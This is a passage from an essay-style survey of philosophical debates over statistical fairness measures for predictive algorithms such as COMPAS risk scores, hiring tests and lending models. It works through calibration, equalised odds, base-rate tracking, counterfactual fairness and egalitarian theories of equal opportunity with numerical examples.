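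But Broome's principle puts no limit on how unequal claims may be. In a society where noblemen really had stronger claims to food than peasants, fairness would require feeding the noblemen better. Broome need not accept that noblemen have stronger claims, but his principle doesn't rule it out, as an egalitarian must. The same is true of Wu's suggestion that fairness is comparative desert, meaning what people deserve given how others fare. If one pickpocket gets three months in prison and another gets three years, the second can complain that this is unfair, and even someone who believed that people deserve very unequal lives could agree.

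Vredenburgh adds the egalitarian premise that everyone has the same basic moral status and an equal claim to pursue a plan of life. With that premise, the theory belongs in Binns's family of egalitarian theories. Broome's bare principle is a rival to the placeholder view as an account of what "fairness" means, but it leaves open whether people's claims are equal. An egalitarian may think that the qualified minority applicants who took the aptitude test have a stronger claim to the job because other employers had discriminated against them. Someone who thinks that only ability counts will disagree, but both can accept Broome's principle.

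## Fairness as even-handed prediction

Some philosophers think fairness in a predictor means being equally trustworthy for different groups. We can ask whether a risk score is as trustworthy for black defendants as for white ones without deciding who deserves bail. On this view, questions about who should get what arise only later, when a court or an employer acts on the prediction.

An even-handed predictor treats like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to this principle. Each side needs a further argument about whether defendants are relevantly alike when they go on to behave the same way or when they receive the same score.

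### People, coins and rooms

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a perfectly fair predictor and checks which fairness measures it violates. Satisfying those measures is therefore not necessary for fairness. By unfairness he means treating individuals unfairly because they belong to a group, which requires, roughly, that their membership causes or explains how they are treated.

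Everyone in his example receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is accurately labeled with its chance of landing heads. Each person then goes to room A or room B, also at random. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well.

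A smaller version of the example has twelve people in each room, with coins that land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| Room | Label | People | Heads | Tails | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | Heads |
| A | 1/6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | Tails |
| B | 3/5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Heads |
| B | 3/7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | Tails |

Six of the twelve coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems do not apply. The predictor still violates ten of the eleven fairness measures that Hedden lists.

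| What must be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 33% |
| False negative rate | 17% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 83% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 83% | 57% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 1 | 0.67 |
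| Overall error rate | 17% | 42% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 50% | 42% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1 | 0.83 |

Only calibration within groups is satisfied, because every label is accurate in both rooms. Predictive parity is one of the violated criteria, so the argument undermines part of Northpointe's defence as well as ProPublica's accusation.

The rates differ because room A happens to contain the easy cases. Most coins in room B are nearly fair, so anyone would often guess their flips wrong. But a person with a given coin would have received the same score and the same prediction in either room.

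Hedden argues that we could attach prizes and penalties to the coin predictions without making them unfair. This is his reply to the objection that a wrong guess about a coin harms nobody. He adds that beliefs may wrong people even when nobody acts on them, and alludes to an incident in 1995, when a woman at the Cosmos Club mistook the African American historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner there, for a member of staff.

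The argument applies to real defendants as well as coins, if we assign the defendants to the two rooms at random and use a calibrated score to predict reoffending. Injustice may have shaped the features that the score relies on, and the error rates may differ between the rooms, but the score is not unfair to anyone for being in room B.

Hedden argues briefly for calibration. Without it, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups, which seems to amount to treating them differently because of their group. But he doubts that calibration is sufficient for fairness. For example, an employer could discard the 450 applicants' aptitude test results and give every minority applicant a score of 0.63 and every majority applicant 0.37. These scores would be perfectly calibrated because they match the groups' base rates, yet they would depend only on each applicant's group.

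A ban on using group membership would exclude such scores, but it can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, and all we know is that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30%. We can then calibrate the scores only by using room membership. Hedden suggests this may be a real dilemma, but he would give up the ban if he had to drop one requirement.

### Matching the base rates

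Benjamin Eva proposed a related measure, "base rate tracking", in 2022. It requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

Eva thinks that a difference in how an algorithm treats two groups needs a matching difference between the groups themselves. A score can fail this test even if it is equally good evidence in both groups. Suppose a lender assigns some borrowers a default risk of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, and in each group 60% of the high scorers and 30% of the low scorers default. If two thirds of one group and one third of the other receive the high score, their default rates are 50% and 40%, a gap of 10 percentage points, but their average scores are 0.63 and 0.37, a gap of 27 points. These scores satisfy only the weaker kind of calibration, which *Reevaluating COMPAS*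 reports that Eva considers insufficient for fairness.

Full calibration within groups rules out such exaggeration. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that base-rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. Hedden's coin reader therefore satisfies base-rate tracking, with an average score of one half in each room. But they also prove that base-rate tracking conflicts with equalised odds except in trivial cases, so replacing calibration with Eva's measure does not avoid the impossibility result.

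Eva uses an example about drivers to argue that calibration is not necessary for fairness. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) reproduces and criticises the example. In the example, an algorithm predicts accidents from drivers' credit scores alone. Each category has 80 drivers, and the figures are as follows.

| Drivers | Score | Accidents implied by the score | Actual accidents |
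|---|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 1/20 | 4 | 3 |
| Young, bad credit | 1/10 | 8 | 3 |
| Old, good credit | 1/20 | 4 | 2 |
| Old, bad credit | 1/10 | 8 | 4 |

The algorithm is not calibrated within age groups, because the young with a score of 1/20 have three accidents and the old with the same score have two. But it is miscalibrated in the opposite direction at a score of 1/10, and the errors cancel out. Both age groups have the same average score and the same accident rate, so Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both.

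Hu replies that an old driver with good credit gets little comfort from hearing that old drivers with bad credit are scored more favourably than they should be. Young drivers also have a complaint, because those with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit although their accident rates are the same. Base-rate tracking does not rule this out because it depends only on group averages. The employer with 450 applicants could even shuffle the scores at random within each group and still satisfy it. Base-rate tracking is therefore at most one requirement of fairness among others.

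Even that is open to doubt, because fairness may require ignoring differences in risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this objection to Eva, using the example of airports that scan every passenger's bags. But scanning every bag is a decision, and an airport could do it and still keep accurate records of who poses more risk. Eva could accept that a fair policy may ignore risk scores without changing his view of the scores.

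### What Emily's score means

Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu objects that each person belongs to many groups. Emily is white, female and 20 years old, and an algorithm gives her a score of 8. Among people with that score, the rate of the predicted outcome is 80% for white people, black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 92.5% for men, 67.5% for women and 70% for white women aged 20. Emily's chance could be 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which group we put her in.

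Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. It would disappear if the score were calibrated for every possible group, but only a perfect predictor achieves that. The aptitude test, for example, misjudged 45 applicants. If we treat those 45 as a group, every prediction about its members is wrong. Computer scientists have developed "multicalibration", which calibrates a score for many overlapping groups at once. This can improve predictions, but Hu points out that an imperfect predictor will still misjudge some people. Someone who knew the right group for each person could look up the frequency in that group, and would not need the assurance that calibration offers.

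In Hedden's example, each coin's label gives its own chance of landing heads, and nothing else about the coin's owner is relevant. The example hides the problem because defendants have no such labels.

Hedden could reply that he is concerned with unfairness to people in virtue of their group membership, so calibration by race only needs to protect them from unfairness as members of a race. Hu doubts that this makes sense when a judge acts on the score alone. If Jamal is a 35-year-old black man and his score is too high, the statistics do not show whether the judge has treated him badly as a black person, as a man or as a 35-year-old.

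Calibration by race still removes a judge's reason to interpret the same score differently for black and white defendants, even if the score does not settle any individual case. But calibration does not explain why we should check race rather than eye colour. Eva proposes choosing groups that are significant because of their social and political history, which brings in considerations from outside the theory of prediction.

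### Calibration in hiring and sentencing

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen rejects calibration as a requirement because people do not demand it of human decision-makers. His example in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* is a hiring committee with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Past sexism has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The committee does not consider sex. It correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones, among both men and women.

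The committee declares 194 men qualified, of whom 162 really are (84%), and 66 women, of whom 18 really are (27%). Its verdict is much better evidence about a man than about a woman. Yet researchers who test employers for bias, by sending out CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, would find nothing wrong with it. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

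1. Lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. Lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the third. Giving up the first would have a strange result. Even if the committee gave every man five extra points, men could complain of bias against them if a "qualified" verdict were still more reliable for men. On the second, he finds no relevant difference between the two settings. If a computer and a committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be odd for only the computer to be unfair. He also finds it irrelevant that courts impose harms while employers offer benefits, and that courts belong to the state.

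He suggests replacing the third claim with a weaker one, that miscalibration in sentencing is unfair unless it reflects different base rates. He is "quite confident" that our judgments about algorithms should match our judgments about hiring, but less sure which of the three claims to drop.

A defender of calibration has two replies. First, the committee gives verdicts rather than probabilities, so the measure it most clearly violates is predictive parity, which Hedden does not consider necessary either. Second, if the committee did report probabilities without considering sex, it would have to give everyone it passed the same figure, 69%, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. It could calibrate its scores only by considering sex, which is the same problem as with the unlabelled coins. Hedden would allow the predictor to use group membership, while Lippert-Rasmussen would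 give up calibration. Most people would probably side with Lippert-Rasmussen about this committee, since calibrating its verdicts would mean demanding stronger evidence from women because other employers had kept them from getting experience.

### When the groups are real

Unlike race, Hedden's rooms have no history of oppression and no influence on the coins people hold. Hedden admits this but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a measure is not necessary for fairness. He is right if the measure is supposed to hold between any two groups. But someone who thinks that error rates must be equal only between groups with an unjust history can accept everything he says about the rooms.

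*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score depends on what other people with similar records did.

It may also matter why one group is harder to predict. Suppose the coins in room B are as strongly biased as those in room A, but a vandal has damaged their labels, which now show each coin's bias only roughly. The predictor could make the same errors as before and remain calibrated. But now people in room B whose coins land heads could complain that someone had destroyed their evidence.

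David Gray Grant, who defends equalised odds as a requirement of fairness, thinks that disadvantaged people are often in a similar position. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts failure to repay loans, so a poor person who would repay has trouble showing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". Equalised odds can pick it up because it compares people who would in fact repay, and checks whether those in one group find it harder to get a loan. (Lazar and Stone likewise think that a predictor's fairness can depend on injustice in the background.)

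Hedden could answer that the vandal is unfair and the predictor is not. In his own comparison, a city charges people for driving at rush hour, which takes a larger share of poor drivers' income. He would keep the charge simple and cut poor people's taxes. But a company that sells risk scores cannot change the tax system. Hedden accepts that a fair algorithm's effects are sometimes a good reason to modify or abandon it. He and Grant may therefore agree about what a lender should do and disagree only about whether the algorithm was unfair.

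Error rates are the same whether room B got its difficult cases through chance or injustice, so we cannot determine from error rates alone whether a vandal was responsible. Grant's argument therefore needs evidence about why a group is hard to predict.

### Weighing the errors equally

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity is ill-suited to measuring fairness because it concerns what we should believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns what we do. For example, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but hold him liable if Bill sues for damages. The evidence is the same in both cases, but how bad a mistake would be differs.

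A little algebra shows how the cost of mistakes sets the standard of proof. Write r for the chance that a defendant is guilty, F for the cost of convicting an innocent person and M for the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting has the lower expected cost when rM is greater than (1 − r)F, or equivalently when

r > F / (F + M)

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should be more than about 91% sure before it convicts. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

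Hellman argues that fairness requires weighing false positives against false negatives in the same way for each group. A court that demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt against white defendants but only a balance of probabilities against black ones would be unfair. To look for such a double standard, she proposes dividing each group's false positive rate by its false negative rate and comparing the results. With the rates that Lippert-Rasmussen gives for COMPAS, the ratio is 1.6 for black defendants (44.9% to 28.0%) and 0.5 for white ones (23.5% to 47.7%). COMPAS thus seems to treat wrongly releasing a black defendant as a worse mistake than wrongly detaining one, and the reverse for white defendants.

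Hellman explains that this appearance can mislead. The aptitude test applies the same cutoff to everyone, so errors carry the same weight in both groups. But its ratio is about 3.5 for the minority and 0.3 for the majority, because more minority applicants are qualified. Hellman therefore thinks unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not constitute it. They give people a reason to spend money on checking the data, and to ask whether the base rates differ because of earlier injustice. That reason is stronger when a group has suffered discrimination before.

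According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King (2025) hold that fairness requires an actor to care equally about each group the algorithm scores. They too treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. The employer with the aptitude test could rebut that evidence by pointing to the single cutoff and the different base rates. Equal ratios would not prove equal care either, since an employer who never thought about the minority might produce them by luck.

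Equal care may even require different cutoffs for different groups. Robert Long argues that a decision-maker should take into account that an error can harm one group more than another. Suppose that wrongly detaining someone and wrongly releasing someone are equally bad in most cases, but that wrongful detention is twice as bad for defendants who would lose their jobs. By the formula above, a court should detain most defendants when their risk exceeds 50%, but those who would lose their jobs only when it exceeds 67%.

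Hellman argues that US law forbids separate cutoffs for black and white defendants but probably allows an algorithm to use race to decide which other information to rely on. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones. An algorithm that took this into account would make fewer errors, which would also narrow the difference between the groups' error ratios.

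### A single test of procedure

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) uses "fairness" for procedures and "justice" for their outcomes. He thinks that whether a computational procedure is non-discriminatory depends on a single formal criterion, the stricter version of predictive parity, which requires both positive and negative predictive values to be equal across groups. The aptitude test meets this criterion, since both values are 90% in each group. On Hinsch's view the test does not discriminate, even though it passes a larger share of the qualified minority applicants than of the qualified majority applicants.

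Hinsch argues that error rates are the wrong measure of someone's risk of being misjudged. A false positive rate describes people who are known to be negative, and nobody needs a prediction about them. A bank deciding on a loan knows the prediction but not the outcome, so it should ask how often such predictions are wrong. An airline passenger who knows he has no bomb can use the false positive rate to work out his risk of a false alarm. But the security staff do not know this, and Hinsch denies that they must always act as if they did.

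Hinsch also argues that unequal error rates may merely reflect unequal base rates, so they indicate unfairness only when predictive values differ too. But unequal base rates can also make predictive values differ. Lippert-Rasmussen's committee has identical error rates for men and women, yet its positive predictive values are 84% and 27%, solely because the base rates differ. This committee is discriminatory by Hinsch's criterion, although it ignores sex and recognises qualified men and qualified women equally well.

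The coin reader also fails the criterion, with positive predictive values of 83% and 60%, even though the base rates in that case are equal. Hinsch tolerates some difference, but a gap of 23 percentage points seems too large. Anyone who agrees with Hedden that the coin reader is perfectly fair has to reject Hinsch's criterion. The criterion is more plausible as a warning sign, like Hellman's ratio, than as the test of whether a procedure discriminates.

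Hinsch argues that a procedure that passes the test must also meet two requirements of distributive justice to be just. The burdens on individuals must be proportionate, and they may not be if a lender turns away young people only because they have no credit history. The burdens must also fit into a just distribution across society. Fair hiring procedures could still leave few women in senior management, and Hinsch thinks this would matter because senior managers make decisions that affect everyone. He also says that algorithms themselves are neither fair nor unfair, and that people can judge them morally only as part of a social practice. His criterion uses only predictions and outcomes, but he applies it to the use of a predictor, whereas Hedden judges the predictor itself.

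### Where this leaves the placeholder view

If Hedden is right, a predictor can be fair or unfair in a sense that does not depend on how society should share out jobs, money or freedom. Binns's proposal would then not cover everything that "fairness" means in machine learning. But a bank with a perfectly calibrated score still has to decide whom to lend to, and that decision raises Binns's questions about what should be equal and whether people are responsible for their position. Hinsch calls these questions of "justice", so part of his disagreement with Binns is about which word to use.

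Even-handed prediction may also depend more on egalitarian concerns than it seems to. Someone has to choose the groups for which a score must be calibrated. The obvious reason to choose race is that societies have treated people unequally because of it, and that reason comes from a theory of equality or discrimination.

The equal-care views are closer to Binns's, since giving everyone's interests the same weight is a way of treating people as equals. But if fairness were only equal care, "fairness" would refer to one egalitarian concern rather than several.

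This debate gives some support to the placeholder view as a description of how scholars talk. Hu observes that Eva writes about fairness to groups, Hedden about fairness to individuals in virtue of their group, and Long about procedural fairness, yet they answer one another as if they were discussing the same thing. They use one word for different ideas, as Binns would expect, but not all of those ideas are egalitarian.

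## Whether the measures express egalitarian principles

If "fairness" stands for several egalitarian concerns, each fairness measure should be traceable to one of them. Most attempts to trace them rely on equality of opportunity, which has two main versions. The formal version requires that posts be open to all and go to the best qualified. The substantive version also requires that everyone have had a sufficient chance to become qualified. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that chooses its warriors in a contest open to every child, although only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The contest meets the formal requirement but not the substantive one.

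### Circumstance, effort and outcome

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, by Hoda Heidari, Michele Loi and colleagues, borrows a model from economics. In this model, a person's circumstance, c, is everything for which nobody should hold her accountable, such as the family she was born into. Her effort, e, is everything that can justify her having more or less than others, which may include native talent. Because "effort" is a misleading word for something so broad, a later version of the theory uses "deservingness" instead. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) adopts this later version.

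A policy φ, such as a hiring procedure, gives people with a particular circumstance and effort a range of possible outcomes. Write F for the distribution of those outcomes. The version of equal opportunity that Heidari and colleagues take from Rawls is

F^φ(· | c, e) = F^φ(· | c′, e), for all circumstances c and c′ and every effort e

This means that people who make the same effort have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances. The economist John Roemer, whose version is luck egalitarian, points out that effort itself depends on circumstance. He therefore replaces e with π, a person's rank among people who share her circumstance:

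F^φ(· | c, π) = F^φ(· | c′, π)

Suppose that effort means years of education and circumstance means sex. Alice has five years of education and Anna has three. Bob has five and Ben has seven. Rawls's version gives Alice the same prospects as Bob, because they have the same education. Roemer's version gives her the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first among applicants of their own sex. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice, even though their education is equal.

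To apply this to predictions, Heidari and colleagues compare what a person gets, A, with what she ought to get given the things she is accountable for, D. The difference, U = A − D, is the benefit or harm she receives from the predictor. Opportunity is equal if people with the same D, or the same rank in D, have the same prospects of U whatever their group. Different choices of A and D give different measures.

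| Measure | What a person ought to get (D) | What a person gets (A) | Version of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The predicted outcome | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | The true outcome | The predicted outcome | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | The size of the error | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity, for both predictions | The predicted outcome | The true outcome | Luck egalitarian |

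The aptitude test with 450 applicants shows how equalised odds follows. A qualified applicant ought to get 1, so her U is 0 if she passes and −1 if she fails. Qualified applicants have the same prospects in both groups only if the true positive rates are equal. An unqualified applicant's U is 1 if he passes and 0 if he fails, so unqualified applicants have the same prospects in both groups only if the false positive rates are equal. On this test, 5% of the qualified minority applicants and 18% of the qualified majority applicants fail, which gives them a U of −1.

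The derivation assumes that people with the same true outcome deserve the same. For COMPAS, this would mean holding defendants accountable for whether the police rearrest them.

The aptitude test classifies 90% of the applicants in each group correctly, so it satisfies equal accuracy. But 20 of its 30 mistakes about minority applicants are in their favour, while 10 of its 15 mistakes about majority applicants are against them. Heidari and colleagues object that equal accuracy ignores this difference.

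Predictive parity is the hardest measure to reconcile with egalitarian principles, because doing so requires assuming that people deserve whatever the system predicts for them. Heidari and colleagues compare this to drunk driving, where the law holds drivers accountable for the risk they take and not only for the accidents they cause. They also imagine an online course in which a computer predicts, from students' study habits, who will pass an oral exam. Students are plausibly responsible for how they study, so a prediction that they will pass should be equally reliable for each racial group. The assumption is less plausible for COMPAS, which uses facts such as crime in a defendant's family.

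The proof also has a gap, because it treats the two possible predictions as two ranks. On the aptitude test, the applicant in the middle of the minority ranking is predicted to be qualified and the applicant in the middle of the majority ranking is not. Roemer would compare these two applicants, since ranking people within groups is meant to correct for differences between the groups. Predictive parity instead compares the top two thirds of the minority with the top third of the majority. The two comparisons match only when the groups have equal selection rates.

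Heidari and colleagues interpret the impossibility theorems as conflicts between moral assumptions. They argue that usually at most one of the assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to want both equalised odds and predictive parity. This is right if desert is the only reason for wanting both measures, but a judge may want scores to be equally reliable across groups whatever defendants deserve.

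Heidari and colleagues also warn that choosing the wrong measure can do serious harm. In a simulation with crime figures from 1,994 American communities, a method that evened out prediction errors between groups left the disadvantaged group with much lower average welfare than one that aimed to raise that group's welfare. This is weak evidence, because only one method aimed at welfare and the researchers made up the welfare functions for the illustration.

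### Sorting the measures by doctrine

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, agree that equality of opportunity is the right framework but object to reducing moral reasoning to proofs. They think proofs obscure the moral views that people need to state when they choose a measure.

They place both fairness through unawareness and "test validity" under formal equality of opportunity. Test validity requires a test to measure qualifications equally accurately in each group. The SAT fails this requirement if it overestimates the qualifications of students who can afford to prepare for it. They report that researchers use demographic parity and equalised odds to represent Rawls's principle, and Roemer's ranking to represent luck egalitarianism.

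Neither measure fits Rawls's principle well. The principle concerns people's opportunities to develop their talents from childhood onwards, and it is too late to provide these by the time a computer scores a job applicant. According to Arif Khan and colleagues, researchers deal with this by assuming that talent and motivation are equally common in every group, so that a contest based on them would give each group the same success rate. This is an argument for demographic parity, but it is harder to see how it supports equalised odds, which compares people by their actual qualifications, already affected by unequal childhoods.

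Roemer ranks people within groups, which avoids having to separate each person's effort from their circumstances. Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate the two. For example, a child born into a circus family may become an acrobat because her parents noticed her talent and trained her, and because she then practised harder. But an employer can't use rankings within groups to choose between the best candidate in one group and the best in another.

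Their own proposal is a spectrum that runs from rewarding existing qualifications to giving people a chance to gain new ones. For example, a law firm might shortlist every certified paralegal who applies and then draw lots for interviews. If "qualified" means certified, the lottery also satisfies equalised odds on average, since certified applicants from every group have the same chance of an interview and uncertified applicants have none. In this case a substantive aim and a familiar measure do lead to the same procedure.

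### Who has a claim to the job?

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, divide the choice of a measure into four moral choices. Someone has to decide how much each decision benefits or harms the person concerned, which groups to compare, which people have equal moral claims, and what a just distribution looks like. If the answer to the last question is equality, the requirement is

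E(U | J = j, A = minority) = E(U | J = j, A = majority)

Here U is the benefit to a person and E is the average. J is the feature that separates people with different claims, so the formula compares only people whose claims are equal. Baumann and colleagues prove that each of the usual group measures follows from some choice of U and J. Their framework also allows patterns other than equality, such as giving priority to the worst off.

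Suppose each of the 450 jobseekers gains a benefit of 1 if selected and 0 otherwise. The result then depends on who has a claim.

| Who has a claim | Average benefit, minority | Average benefit, majority | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.67 (200 of 300) | 0.33 (50 of 150) | Demographic parity |
| Qualified applicants only | 0.95 (180 of 190) | 0.82 (45 of 55) | Equal true positive rates |

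The majority does worse under either choice, but by different amounts. If only qualified applicants have a claim, equality would move five or six of the 225 places that qualified people now hold, compared with about 33 under demographic parity.

Neither calculation accounts for the other employers who reject minority applicants, because U records only what this employer provides. An egalitarian might argue that people who have suffered discrimination have a stronger claim. But if J separates applicants on that basis, and only minority applicants have suffered discrimination, there are no majority applicants with the same claim to compare them with. The formula can express that equal claims deserve equal benefits, but not how much more a stronger claim deserves.

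The framework is more useful for showing that a favourable decision is not always a benefit. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug with side effects that are more common in a minority group. Over a year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. The drug is therefore worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. If the hospital already treats everyone above 50%, raising the minority's treatment rate to achieve demographic parity means treating patients below 50%, whose health the drug would be expected to worsen. For example, a patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects can expect to lose 0.48 years with the drug and 0.4 without it.

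Baumann and colleagues also consider only groups in which membership has at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. This excludes Hedden's two rooms, which have no effect on anyone's coin, so his example is not a counterexample to their theory.

### The Graduate School and Jobs cases

These derivations show that a measure follows from a principle under certain assumptions. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, who defend the placeholder view, test how well measures match principles when people use the measures in good faith in realistic settings. For each pair, they ask whether satisfying the measure is necessary for satisfying the principle and whether it is sufficient.

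They start with fairness through unawareness and formal equality of opportunity. In their Graduate School case, a system that never receives applicants' race learns from records heavily biased against a small minority. Other features reveal who belongs to the minority, and the system rejects some minority applicants on that basis. The system satisfies the measure, even though these applicants had no real chance of admission. In the Jobs case, the stress of the testing environment lowers minority applicants' scores on an aptitude test, although they are just as qualified as everyone else. The employer adjusts their scores to correct for this. The adjustment violates the measure because it uses group membership, but it makes the scores a better guide to merit.

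Equalised odds expresses egalitarian principles no better. In a second Graduate School case, members of a disadvantaged minority are more likely to be qualified, and an accurate system would pass a larger share of qualified applicants from the minority than from the majority. To keep these rates equal, the school rejects some minority applicants who are probably qualified. In the second Jobs case, the employer considers all 450 applicants on merit, but the test violates equalised odds. Under the lottery that would equalise the odds, people would also lose places because of their group.

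### Was the aptitude test fair?

Castro and colleagues judge the aptitude test fair. It is equally accurate and reliable for both groups, so they do not regard its unequal error rates as arbitrary. Those rates follow from the groups' different base rates. The test also reduces an existing inequality, because it helps people whom other employers turn away and does not harm the worst off.

This last reason is important. If we swap the labels in the table, so that the disadvantaged minority is the group with fewer qualified members, the test remains just as accurate and reliable. But it now misses 18% of the qualified minority applicants and only 5% of the qualified majority applicants. Castro and colleagues would probably not call that fair, since they think it is unfair to favour calibration over equalised odds in COMPAS. A critic who thinks the fairness of a test should not depend on which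 group is disadvantaged can therefore reject their verdict.

A critic could also deny that the test satisfies formal equality of opportunity, since qualified majority applicants are more than three times as likely to fail it as qualified minority applicants. The strength of this objection depends on why they fail more often. Perhaps other employers have already hired the strongest majority candidates, so the qualified ones still looking for work are closer to the borderline, where any test makes more mistakes. In that case, people of equal ability may have had the same chance whatever their group. But the test might contain questions that suit the minority's schooling, so that majority applicants do worse than equally able minority applicants. The numbers are compatible with both explanations. The discrimination by other employers makes the first more plausible, but a critic who suspects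 the second doesn't have to accept the test as fair.

### The law-school model

Formal equality of opportunity can also fall short of fairness. A graduate school might use a test that ranks applicants correctly by ability, but that poorer minority applicants could not afford to prepare for. This violates substantive equality of opportunity. Counterfactual fairness seems a natural way to measure substantive equality of opportunity because it excludes advantages that come from race or sex.

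Castro and colleagues adapt an example from Kusner and colleagues. A law school predicts applicants' first-year grades from their college grades and LSAT (law-school admission test) scores, and admits anyone with a predicted average of at least 3.7. Jones, a white man, has a college average of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 150. His predicted average is 3.8, so he gets in.

In the causal model for this example, race, sex and studiousness all affect college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades, but race and sex do not affect studiousness. The check for counterfactual fairness has three steps:

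1. Use Jones's race, sex, grades and score to work out how studious he is. The answer is 7 out of 10.
2. Change his race and sex to those of a black woman, keep studiousness at 7, and calculate the grades and LSAT score that the model now implies.
3. Make the prediction again from these new figures.

The new prediction is below 3.7, so the admissions system is not counterfactually fair. Admitting people for their studiousness would be fair in this sense if the model is right, because neither race nor sex affects studiousness in the model. But if racism lowers black families' wages, and the resulting stress makes it harder to study, then race does affect studiousness and the policy is not counterfactually fair.

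Even with the right model, counterfactual fairness is not enough for substantive equality of opportunity. Suppose a law school's applicants come from two racially integrated colleges, and one college starts offering a pre-law course after the students have enrolled. If the law school admits people who passed the course, race makes no difference to admission, so the policy is counterfactually fair. But students at the other college never had the chance to take the course.

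Counterfactual fairness is also not necessary for substantive equality of opportunity. Suppose an employer who needs a Spanish-speaking intern gives applicants a language test. Every applicant had the opportunity to learn Spanish at school, but some Hispanic applicants learned it at home. Their ethnicity affects their scores, so the test is not counterfactually fair, yet Castro and colleagues see no objection to it. Even if the other applicants had to give up a class in another language to learn Spanish, they had a *sufficient* chance to become qualified, which is all that substantive equality of opportunity requires as Castro and colleagues define it.

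Counterfactual fairness can conflict with luck egalitarianism even when the list of protected attributes is extended to everything people do not choose. Castro and colleagues imagine a bank that insures business loans according to the quality of each owner's future decisions. It insures Frank, who has a long record of foolish decisions but will not make another soon, and rejects Rita, who has always been careful but is about to make one mistake. A meteorite then destroys Frank's business and Rita makes her mistake, but only Frank is covered. The bank satisfies the extended measure because it used only choices for which people are responsible. Most luck egalitarians would still object, because they look at a person's whole record of choices, and Rita's is better.

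### Equal treatment as a liberal idea

In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, the computer scientists Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) trace equal opportunity to egalitarians such as Rawls, but they see demographic parity as an attempt to express a non-egalitarian tradition, the liberalism of Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick, which others call libertarianism. They take this liberalism to require equal treatment regardless of protected attributes, and they think researchers wrongly translated equal treatment into equal outcomes. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026), reprints the paper and presents equal treatment as a matter of how a model reaches its decisions.

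One proposed measure of equal treatment uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each feature. A model treats two groups equally if these contributions have the same distribution in both. A second model checks this by predicting people's group from the contributions alone. If it does better than chance, the treatment is unequal. Since the contributions add up to the prediction, equal treatment guarantees demographic parity.

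The reverse does not hold. Suppose a hiring model adds up points for experience and exams. Every man gets 3 for experience and 1 for exams, while every woman gets 1 for experience and 3 for exams. Everyone totals 4, so demographic parity holds, but the second model could correctly identify every man and woman from the separate scores.

It is doubtful that this measure captures neutral treatment. The hiring model used one formula for everybody, which many people would consider neutral. Mougan and colleagues give anonymous peer review as a setting where equal treatment is the right ideal. But if one group submitted better papers, anonymous review would accept more of that group's work. This would violate demographic parity, and therefore also equal treatment as they measure it. The measure is stricter about outcomes than demographic parity, even though it is meant for people who accept unequal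 outcomes.

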